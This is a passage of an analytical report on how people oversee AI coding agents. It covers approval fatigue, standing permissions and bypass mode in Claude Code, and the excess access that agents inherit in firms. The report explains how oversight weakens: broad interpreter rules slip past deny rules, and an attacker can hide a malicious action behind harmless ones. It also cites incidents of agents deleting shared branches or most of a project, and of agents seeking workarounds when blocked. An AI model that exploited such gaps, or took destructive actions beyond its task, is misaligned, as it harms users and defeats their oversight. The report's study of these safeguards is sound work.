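Three things limit how far these numbers can be trusted. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it in the post that announced auto mode as the default, so it had a commercial reason to want manual approval to look bad. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read a command that would delete it. The post also omits how many safe requests the testers or the model refused in the study, which matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous request by refusing everything.

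The testers probably also did better than ordinary users would because they were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, and because the commands were clearly dangerous. The real incidents Anthropic described in March were subtler. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code project), and it started deleting copies on the shared server as well. A request to approve that deletion fits the task, so it is easier to approve by mistake than a command unrelated to the work.

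It is hard to say how these biases balance out, but the conclusion would hold even if the 13.6% were much too low. With this many testers, chance alone would move that figure by only about two percentage points either way. If developers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of AI tools, is a useful outside reader because he had predicted a major coding-agent security disaster for 2026. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's prompt injection results and pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. But he accepted the finding about people, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real".

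### When danger is rare

Human reviewers have done much better in other tests. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses 409,000 decisions from a timed browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each action in an agent's simulated day of email, travel and shopping.

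| Test | Reviewers | How often a bad request appeared | Share of bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wauters | Players of an online game | About 34% of commands | 66% |
| Yan | 34 people without software backgrounds | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 14% |

The players did even better on the most blatant threats, missing only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases a whole disk. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands that Anthropic also considered clearly dangerous. Knowledge of commands probably doesn't explain the gap, since the testers were professionals and the players were people playing a browser game. But the players knew that attacks were coming, and about one in every three commands they saw was an attack.

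Psychologists have studied this pattern for years and call it the low-prevalence effect. People miss what they are searching for much more often when it is rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer, and baggage screeners have missed as many as 95%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that targets turn up well under 1% of the time in cancer screening and baggage checks. Dangerous requests from a coding agent may be about as rare.

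The effect could explain why Anthropic's testers did badly even at the start. A tester a few minutes into a session isn't tired, but has seen a run of harmless requests and has no reason to expect a harmful one. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

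The three tests in the table differ in more than the frequency of danger, and looking for a shape on a screen is different from reading a command, so comparing them requires some caution. Yan's "bad" requests were overreach, and a reasonable person might welcome some of them. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People who clicked without reading wouldn't have made that distinction, so participants must have deliberately approved some of the 40% that got through.

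If users miss dangerous requests because they are rare, one remedy could be to add fake ones and tell users when they miss one. Psychologists have tried something similar. The *Individual differences* paper describes seven attempts by one team to reduce the effect, and only one improved detection. That attempt mixed in bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people how they had done, but it also led them to report more targets that weren't there.

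With agents, such false alarms block work. Players of Wauters's game were primed to expect attacks, and 45% of the time they refused a routine command that clears out old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Training developers to be this suspicious would make reviews safer but agents much slower, which would give the developers a new reason to turn the requests off.

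### Android's permission screens

People ignored permission requests long before they had agents. Around 2012, Android phones listed the permissions an app wanted when the user installed it, and the user could accept them or cancel the installation. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched others install apps in a laboratory. According to slides by Egelman (2012), a co-author, 17.5% of survey respondents said they looked at the permissions, and 17% of laboratory participants looked at them during installation. Another 42% of the laboratory participants did not know the permissions existed.

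These users saw the screen only once per app, and few people install many apps in one day, so they didn't have the kind of approval fatigue that coding agents cause. The more likely problem is that the screen appeared when they had already decided what they wanted, and it delayed them from getting it. A developer waiting for an agent to finish is in much the same position, but many times a day.

Felt and colleagues also compared what people said with what they did, and the two matched closely. Salerno and colleagues had only self-reports, in which nearly half of respondents said they read requests carefully. That is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, though the two groups differ and careful readers can still miss things.

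### Requests that are hard to judge

Paying attention to a request helps only if the request makes clear what will happen, and often it doesn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and counts the user's review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had allowed all actions to run without asking. In 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. One example is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains.

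In Wauters's game, the threat that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. The command runs a script stored in the project, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. Players approved it even though the agent's log displayed the script's contents just above the request. They missed the three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that tried to send data out.

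A familiar command may run a script that an agent wrote earlier. A developer could approve the edit to the project file and, an hour later, the command, and neither request would look wrong by itself. Approving actions one at a time is therefore a poor way to catch a danger that comes from combining them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users shouldn't be blamed for this, because companies and policymakers tell them to review and double-check what agents do while the products give them almost no means of doing so. Theirs is a position paper, but the survey evidence gives it some support. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what will change, approved dangerous actions less readily. Clear descriptions don't fully solve the problem, however. Yan's participants saw every action described in plain language, including the amount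 of money or the recipient, and still let 40% of the overreach through.

### Habituation or earned trust

Approving more requests could also be a sensible response to an agent proving reliable, rather than a failing. This explanation is strongest for people who review agents' work over months.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that someone looks over before they become part of it. The reviews span seven months of 2025 and come from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests on public GitHub projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines of code fell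 from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers look less closely after many uneventful reviews. The alternative is that the agents' code improved and reviewers noticed. Yu and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, because the agents received updates during 2025 and the study has no direct measure of code quality.

On the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agent-written ones rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This shows that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything, but we would expect the same pattern if the agents' code had improved and the human code had not.

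The decline in comments has the same weakness. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, and Yu and colleagues argue that someone with well-founded trust would approve more while inspecting just as closely. That may be true, but comments are only a rough measure of inspection, since better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on.

Yu and colleagues' best argument is that when they included both the date and the number of earlier reviews in a statistical model, the number of reviews predicted approval and the date hardly did. If better code were the cause, approval should track the date, since everyone gets the updated agents at about the same time. The result favours habituation, or at least some change within each reviewer. It is not decisive, because the date and the number of reviews rise together in any one person's record, and half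 of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which makes the two hard to separate. A reviewer can also learn from experience, with good reason, that an agent is better than it first seemed.

The study therefore gives good evidence that scrutiny falls with experience, but much weaker evidence that it falls too far. Testing that would require planting known faults in pull requests and seeing whether experienced reviewers catch fewer of them. Even at the end, these reviewers' approval rate was only 42%, so they were not approving everything by reflex, as people with a 97% rate might be.

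Something similar may be true of Claude Code users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. It lists growing trust and a better product among the likely reasons. Wu and colleagues, citing records of millions of sessions, add that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. On this reading, experienced users still supervise the agent, but they watch for trouble instead of answering every request. This works well when an agent drifts off course gradually, but a deletion may finish before anyone can interrupt it.

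### A model of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs down with use, then sending a person more requests could make an agent less safe. Turan shows how with a simple formula for the reviewer's reliability:

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the reviewer's load, the number of requests they have handled so far, including the current one. Their reliability, r(l), is the chance that they catch a dangerous request at that load. C is their capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they begin to tire. The slope is how much reliability they lose with each request beyond C, and r_min is the floor below which reliability never falls. The formula has no term for recovery, so it describes a stretch of work without a proper break.

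With C = 25, a slope of 0.02 and r_min = 0.2, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 requests. At request 45, the chance of catching one is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 60%. At request 65, it falls to 20%, the floor, and stays there.

Now suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a day, with the dangers spread evenly among them, and the reviewer sees them all. The reviewer's chances of catching a danger add up to 25 for the first 25 requests, 23.6 for the next 40 and 7 for the last 35. The total is 55.6 out of 100, so the reviewer catches about 56% of the dangers.

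Suppose instead that a filter halves the number of requests by letting 50 run without review, and that those 50 include 10% of the dangerous actions. The reviewer now sees 50 requests and never becomes as tired. The chances of catching a danger in each request add up to 25 + 18.5 = 43.5 out of 50, or 87%. The reviewer catches 87% of the remaining 90%, or about 78% of all dangerous actions. That is far more than without the filter, even though some now run unreviewed.

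With these numbers, the filter could perform much worse, letting through up to 36% of the dangers, before reviewing everything became the better choice.

Turan simulated a fuller version using the 125 labelled actions and a language model to score each one's risk. With a reviewer capacity of 25, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous actions through. The best setting sent 64% of all actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. An attacker can exploit the same effect by burying a malicious action behind harmless ones. If a system sends 88% of routine actions for review, a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones is approved 40% of the time. If the system sends only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions.

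All of this depends on a curve that Turan assumed and did not fit to data from people. He says that a perfectly reliable fresh reviewer is optimistic, and the measurements suggest that it is very optimistic. The formula has a fresh reviewer catching 100% of dangerous commands, but Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions. Yan's participants missed two in five, even though they answered only 18 requests each and the formula has no decline in the first 25.

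Suppose, as a rough guess, that a more realistic reviewer catches 17% of the dangers in the first 50 requests and 5% in the next 50. Reviewing all 100 requests then catches 11% of the dangers. With the same filter, the reviewer catches 17% of the remaining 90%, which is about 15% of the total. The filter still helps, and it could lose about a third of the dangers before the result was worse than reviewing everything. But 85% of the dangers get through with the filter, compared with 89% without it. Reducing the number of requests therefore helps a lot if the reviewer starts out alert, but hardly at all if the reviewer was never reading closely.

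Yan's study also gives a reason to doubt that the number of requests matters most. Another 35 participants first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose to have the agent ask each time. They faced 10.9 requests on average, while participants who had to approve each action individually faced 18. Yet they approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. The comparison is imperfect because Yan didn't assign all of these participants at random and they saw only the requests that their own rules sent back to them.

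## How single approvals become standing permissions

A user who is tired of permission requests can change the settings so that fewer appear. Claude Code makes this easy by including a standing permission among the possible answers to a request. The user may be thinking only about the command on the screen, but that answer also covers later commands.

### From one approval to bypass mode

In Anthropic's example of a permission request, Claude Code asks to run a project's tests with the command "npm test". Answering "Yes" runs the command once. The next option is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so someone who picks this option after seeing one command permits every later command in the project that begins with "npm test". If the agent has joined several commands on one line, choosing this option can save up to five permission rules at once.

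Claude Code puts some limits on these clicks. It offers "don't ask again" only when the request can show everything that answer would allow, and approvals of file changes lapse when the session ends. But a user can write a broader rule by hand. For example, "git log *" lets the agent look through a project's history, but removing one word to make it "git *" permits every command of the version control program git, including ones that discard unsaved work or publish code.

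Bypass mode removes nearly all the remaining approval requests. Users can turn it on by starting Claude Code with the "--dangerously-skip-permissions" option, or make it the default for every session in their personal settings. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines. A project's settings file can't turn it on, so downloading a stranger's project doesn't disable approval requests this way.

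| User's choice | What then runs without asking | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Nothing further | One command |
| "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" | Commands that begin with "npm test" | All future sessions in the project, until someone deletes the rule |
| A hand-written rule for "python *" | Any Python command | Until someone deletes the rule |
| Bypass mode | Nearly everything | One session, or every session if it is the default |

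Other products offer similar shortcuts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows a permission request from OpenAI's Codex after a user asked it to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. One of the answers was to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place, which would have approved a whole type of edit when the user needed only one.

### Why a rule for Python permits almost anything

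The command "python" runs whatever program it receives, whether in a file or in the command itself. An allow rule for "python *" checks only that a command starts with "python". It therefore matches a command that runs the project's tests, but also commands that delete the user's documents, send the user's private keys to a server, or start other programs, including ones that Claude Code would otherwise have asked about.

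All this code runs under the user's own account, so it can generally do whatever the user could do without entering another password. Only limits outside the approval system still apply. The operating system protects its own files, a sandbox blocks what it was set up to block, and remote services check credentials. But many credentials are stored in files the account can read.

A rule that allows Python also weakens the user's deny rules. A rule that blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting files, matches only that text in the command, so it doesn't stop Python's own function for deleting files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of file problems, including this workaround. In 77 of the reports, a restriction on the agent's built-in file tools failed to cover shell commands that did the same thing.

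Rules for other interpreters (programs that run code), such as Node and Ruby, have the same effect. Anthropic suspends all such rules when a user enters auto mode, along with rules for the whole shell and for package managers' "run" commands, because they would let the agent run arbitrary code without review. Anthropic describes its list of rules to suspend as a best effort.

Even a rule for one exact command, such as "python test.py", is only as narrow as the agent's permission to change that file.

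### How many users have broad rules

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules that were "essentially equivalent in practice". The last two figures are most naturally read as shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who had written a shell rule had written one broad enough to run arbitrary code. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about half had done so.

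The share of users with a shell rule was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Part of that growth would happen even if nobody became less careful, because shell rules don't expire and users who stay longer have more time to write one. The growth can't continue at that pace for long, since every user would have a shell rule by mid-2027.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure is less informative because it groups users who saved a rule for running tests with those who turned off all approval requests.

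More worrying, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some presumably ran inside containers, where Anthropic recommends the mode, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. The figure also counts sessions, not people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Still, a quarter of all interactive sessions would have to run in containers for this use of bypass mode to be safe. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

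These figures come from the same August post that announced auto mode as the default, and they describe users before that change. Requests to run shell commands now often include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so many users who would once have ended up in bypass mode may now let a model handle approvals instead.

### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with no manual approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

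Anthropic takes the favourable view that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. Users also had some reason to trust the agent more. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic therefore advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action, but to focus on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene.

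The other reading is that oversight has eroded and people interrupt for other reasons. They most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds. Some of the corrections may have stopped something harmful, but stopping a dangerous action isn't on Anthropic's list of common reasons. Experienced users are evidently watching whether the work is going well, but they might still miss a command that deletes the wrong folder.

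A rough calculation helps to test whether people just swapped refusals for interruptions. Suppose experience changes only how often people turn off approvals, and not how they behave once they have. Let m be the interruption rate when the user approves actions manually, and a the rate when everything runs automatically. Then

0.8m + 0.2a = 5%

0.6m + 0.4a = 9%

The solution is m = 1% and a = 21%, so the change in settings could explain the whole increase only if users interrupted about one turn in five whenever approvals were off. That seems high. More likely, experienced users also interrupt more within a given setting, either because they watch more closely or, as Anthropic suggests in a footnote, because they take on harder tasks that need more input.

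The experienced users are also an unusual group. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who had a bad experience with automatic approval may have used the product less or stopped. Anthropic also notes that new users start with manual approval by default, so some of the change could be people finding the setting they already wanted.

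Both readings can be right, because they apply to different actions. Monitoring suits mistakes that the user can undo, and software is easier to test and review than most kinds of work. But monitoring can come too late for an irreversible action. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. A user could require approval for those and monitor the rest, whereas full automatic approval removes the gate for all of them.

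### What happens when people write rules in advance

People who approve too much when they are busy might make better decisions beforehand. Yan tested this with 113 US residents from outside the software industry, including the 34 from the previous section who approved every action individually. All supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

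For another 44 participants, a model had already reviewed the actions. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically, but none of them were overreach.

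| | Approval of every action | Model review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than the design with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Agents completed nearly all the necessary actions under every design.

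Few of the overreach actions resulted from permissive rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under this design, a person had approved 133 at the time, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Selection explains part of the gap in approval rates mentioned earlier (67% for people who set rules and 40% for people asked to approve every action), because the most cautious people could choose "never" and then didn't see the requests. But selection can't explain most of the gap. If every action a rule blocked counts as a refusal and every action a rule allowed counts as an approval, 148 of 245 overreach actions (60%) still went ahead.

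Yan's data can't show why. Perhaps people who have just set rules feel they have already dealt with the risk, or assume that a request that gets through must be reasonable. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so they apparently didn't notice the weaker protection.

Yan added 19 of the 35 rule-setters later, without random assignment. The gap was 25 points in the original randomised group, which had only 16 rule-setters, so the late additions didn't create it. A bigger weakness is that participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation with no money or data of their own at stake.

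Yan calls the result a gap between preference and commitment. The clearest case is private information. Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without stopping any useful work. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". Choosing "ask" was understandable, since they didn't know what would come up that day. But an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and when participants in this experiment were asked, they usually said yes.

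A "never" rule wouldn't be foolproof in a real product either, because software has to recognise each tool's category. Yan built a classifier to do this from the tools' descriptions, and it let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

Yan's participants hardly ever granted a standing permission, while about half of Claude Code's command-line users had. The most likely reason is that Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests, while a developer may answer hundreds in a week. "Ask" is the natural choice for someone who hasn't been interrupted often. But it is the only one of the three answers that leads to more interruptions, so people have the most reason to change it later. Testing this would require following the same people from their first rules through several months of use.

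### The reasons people give

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Several interviewees said they gradually lost interest in permission requests. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said they had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read anything the agent produced. A third sometimes went straight to bypass mode.

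Other reasons are more defensible. In the survey, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, 81.3% when the access had clear bounds, and 57.0% when they trusted the tool or company from experience or reputation. A sandbox reduces the damage an agent can do, which is a good argument for requiring fewer approvals inside one. Some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept credentials or certain commands off limits, and 22.4% of survey respondents refused blanket permission altogether.

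Of the respondents, 61.7% also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it administrator rights. An allow rule for Python is hard to reconcile with the first limit, since it lets the agent read any sensitive file the user's account can open. The survey didn't check people's settings, and its respondents may differ from the users in Anthropic's data. But because interpreter rules are so common, some people who would refuse a direct request to read their passwords have probably already allowed it indirectly.

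*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them complaints on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. In 80 cases, users had turned off all approval requests. The paper explains that these users had to choose between accepting the risk and answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

In one report, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, switched off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could clean up duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a legitimate reason to permit deletion, but the permission remained after that reason no longer applied.

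Sandboxes can erode in the same way. They often block legitimate work such as running tests or building a program, and some products then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. The paper found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off completely.

Bypass mode can lead to serious harm. In these reports, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved data or secrets that the user could not fully recover. The reports can't be used to estimate how often bypass mode leads to harm, because people rarely file one when nothing goes wrong.

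### Why repeated approval is poor evidence of a preference

Some research systems predict people's future permission choices from their past ones. Salerno and colleagues warn against taking repeated approvals as a sign that the user would like to stop being asked, because those approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline.

How much a run of approvals reveals depends on how the user would behave if they did not want a standing permission. Suppose it is equally likely at first that a user does or doesn't want one for some type of command. A user who wants it approves 99% of requests. An attentive user who doesn't want it approves 60%, because they refuse the ones that look wrong. After ten approvals in a row, the odds in favour of wanting the permission are

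(0.99 / 0.60)¹⁰ ≈ 150 to 1

Now suppose that the user who doesn't want it is tired and approves 95% of requests anyway. The same ten approvals give odds of

(0.99 / 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 1.5 to 1

The approval raises the probability that the user wants the permission from 50% to only 60%. These percentages are made up, but users approve more than 90% of Claude Code's permission requests, so a small increase is probably more realistic than a large one. A system that learns from clicks would then be learning mostly from users' habit of approving.

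Even a carefully considered approval may not apply to the next case. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how an agent should handle two examples from each category. The rule-setters gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases. If someone's answers about spending money differ from one purchase to the next, approval of the first is weak evidence that they would approve the second.

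Yan suggests using repeated approvals only to propose a narrow rule, which the user then confirms. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to one colleague could allow all future messages to that colleague and still be asked about messages to anyone else. This would keep much of the convenience, although a tired user might confirm the proposal without reading it.

Another approach is to attach permissions to files and folders, which are more stable than commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, an experimental file system in which users allow or refuse access to particular files and folders, whatever command the agent uses to reach them. A saved approval for one folder therefore can't become permission for everything Python can do. YoloFS also holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it matched the usual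 99% success rate and interrupted the user less often. YoloFS covers only files, so it can't take back an email or a payment.

### Why people seldom withdraw a permission

Anthropic's figures cover the rules people have, not the ones they delete, so the evidence about revocation is indirect. But users have little incentive to delete a rule. An excessive permission tends to go unnoticed, and deleting it immediately brings back the approval requests, while the harm that deletion would prevent will probably not happen that day.

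A Claude Code user removes a rule by opening the "/permissions" screen, finding the rule and deleting it. The screen lists every rule and the settings file it came from, which is more than some products offer. But a developer with a dozen projects may have a separate list of saved rules in each, and has to remember to check them. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees wanted a permanent display of active permissions, and 57.9% of survey respondents wanted lasting records or logs of what agents had done.

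The rate of removal matters a great deal in the long run. Suppose that each week a share g of the users without a broad rule add one, and a share r of the users with a broad rule delete it. Ignoring people who join or leave, the share of users with a broad rule eventually settles at

g / (g + r)

If half of users have a rule, nobody deletes one, and the share grows by one point a week, then g, the weekly rate at which users without a rule add one, is about 2%. If 2% of users with a rule deleted it each week, the share would settle at 50%. If only 0.1% did, it would reach about 95%, even though very few people add a rule in any given week.

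Putting an expiry date on approvals would raise r without any action by the user. Claude Code already expires approvals for file changes when the session ends, but not approvals for shell commands, which can do more damage. If those expired too, users would have to approve the same harmless commands again, and some would respond by turning on bypass mode.

Auto mode suspends broad rules without deleting them from the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems, so a careful user may switch from auto to manual mode for that work. If they wrote a rule for "python *" months ago, it takes effect again, and the agent can run any Python command without a person or a model reviewing it.

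## Why firms give agents more access than a task needs

An allow rule on a developer's computer widens what an agent can do there. An agent working for a firm can often also reach customer records, payment systems and live services. The firm originally gave much of that access to an employee or a program for some other job, and the agent inherited it.

### Where an agent's access comes from

Many agents work through an employee's account. When a salesperson logs in to the customer database and starts an agent, the database treats the agent's requests as the salesperson's own. This appeals to firms largely because it needs no extra setup. But the salesperson's account has enough access for a whole job, including tasks that come up twice a year, while the agent may only have to summarise yesterday's calls.

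Sharing an account also makes it harder to tell from the records who did what. More than two-thirds of organisations can't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). The alliance is a non-profit, but Aembit, which sells access management, commissioned the survey, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*.

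Other agents use a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. A billing application's account, for example, has to allow everything the application does for every customer. An agent that uses it to answer a question about one invoice can therefore read every customer's invoices. If several programs share the account, removing a permission is risky because it may break a program that nobody was thinking about.

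An agent can also find a key that nobody meant to give it. Developers save keys and tokens in files so that scripts can run unattended, and a coding agent that can read the developer's files can usually read those too. The key was created for a different task, so its scope may have nothing to do with the agent's task.

The security vendor CyberArk found that 45% of enterprises apply the same privileged access controls to agents as to people, according to the *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* from the access-control company Oso. Some security managers think this is a mistake. Michael Scott, the security chief at the data company Immuta, thinks agents need lower trust than the users they act for (Zorz, 2026, *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*).

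### What the 96% figure counts

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) analyses the permissions of 2.4 million users of business applications. They held 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 each, and did not use 96% of them over 90 days. Oso attributes this to firms deliberately granting broad access so that nobody gets stuck waiting for it.

Oso, which sells software for controlling agents' permissions, produced the study with Cyera, a data security company that sells AI security products. Both gain if firms worry about unused access. The figure comes from records of what people did, so it is better evidence than an opinion survey, but it depends heavily on how Oso counted.

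Oso defines a permission as one action on one type of resource, such as reading documents. A user who can read 500 sales records and opens one of them in 90 days has therefore used that permission, and the 96% figure doesn't count the other 499 records as unused. Oso reports separately that workers opened only 9% of the sensitive data available to them.

Other features of the method also raise the figure. Someone who prepares the annual accounts may need a permission but not use it for nine months, so an unused permission isn't always unnecessary. A firm that divides access finely also has more permissions to leave unused than a firm with one permission for everything. Oso says its customers have some of the most advanced authorisation systems in the market, so they may divide access more finely than most.

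The 96% also includes people who did nothing at all. According to SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, users who took any action exercised 17% of their permissions. If active and inactive users hold about the same number of permissions, and a is the share of users who were active, then

a × 17% = 4%

which makes a about 24%. On that assumption, roughly three-quarters of the users took no action in the applications for three months. The firm could close many of those accounts without slowing anyone down.

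An agent is more likely to inherit access from someone who is using it, so 83% is a better estimate of the excess than 96%. That figure counts only access the person didn't use at all in three months, so the unused share for any one task would be higher.

Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) presents the study as the first empirical measurement of its kind. In a comparison of ChatGPT and Claude connectors that was independent of Oso and Cyera, Zhu and colleagues also found excess access. But their comparison can't confirm the 96% figure, because they counted operations that a connector's tools could never need, not operations that people didn't use.

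### Why unused permissions matter more once an agent holds them

Most employees don't know everything their accounts allow, and they have little time or reason to find out. Oso argues that agents are different because they routinely test what they can do, work at machine speed and may repeat or escalate failed attempts. That is a vendor's generalisation, but agents do often look for another way to finish a task when they run into an obstacle.

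The amount of work matters even if the agent is as careful as the person it replaces. Suppose an account can delete customer records, and each task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a wrongful deletion. An employee who does 20 tasks a day for 250 days a year completes 5,000 tasks and has about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful deletion. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a day over the same period completes 250,000 and has about a 92% chance. To be as safe as the employee over the year, the agent would have to be 50 times less likely to delete records wrongly on each task.

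These numbers are made up, and many agents do far fewer tasks. But they illustrate why a firm can tolerate a permission for years that becomes dangerous soon after an agent inherits it. In Oso's data, 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data.

Removing a permission would eliminate the risk it creates, however many tasks the agent does, provided no other credential allows the same actions. Making the agent more careful only reduces the risk per task, and the firm may then offset that reduction by giving the agent more tasks.

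### What 1,100 decision-makers said

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said AI at their organisations now does things on its own that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. When asked for their two main controls, only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do.

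Illumio published the survey, which covered ten markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). The company sells network segmentation, which blocks unnecessary connections between a firm's systems, so it benefits when firms restrict what agents can reach. But only 27% of respondents said that advanced AI had made segmentation more important, a result that doesn't help Illumio's case.

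The 70% figure shows that approval gates are disappearing, but it doesn't measure how much agents can do without them. A firm that lets an agent close duplicate support tickets without approval counts the same as one that lets an agent change its live systems. The question also has little to do with excess access, since a firm can drop an approval gate and still give the agent narrow credentials.

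*Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey that seems to contradict this finding, with 77% of companies hesitating to let AI act without human approval. Both findings can be true if firms let AI make small decisions and keep large ones for people. The answers to Illumio's more specific questions fit this explanation. Only 29% were comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised, and 26% with AI granting or revoking access permissions. The 26% still seems high, because an agent that can grant permissions may be able to widen its own.

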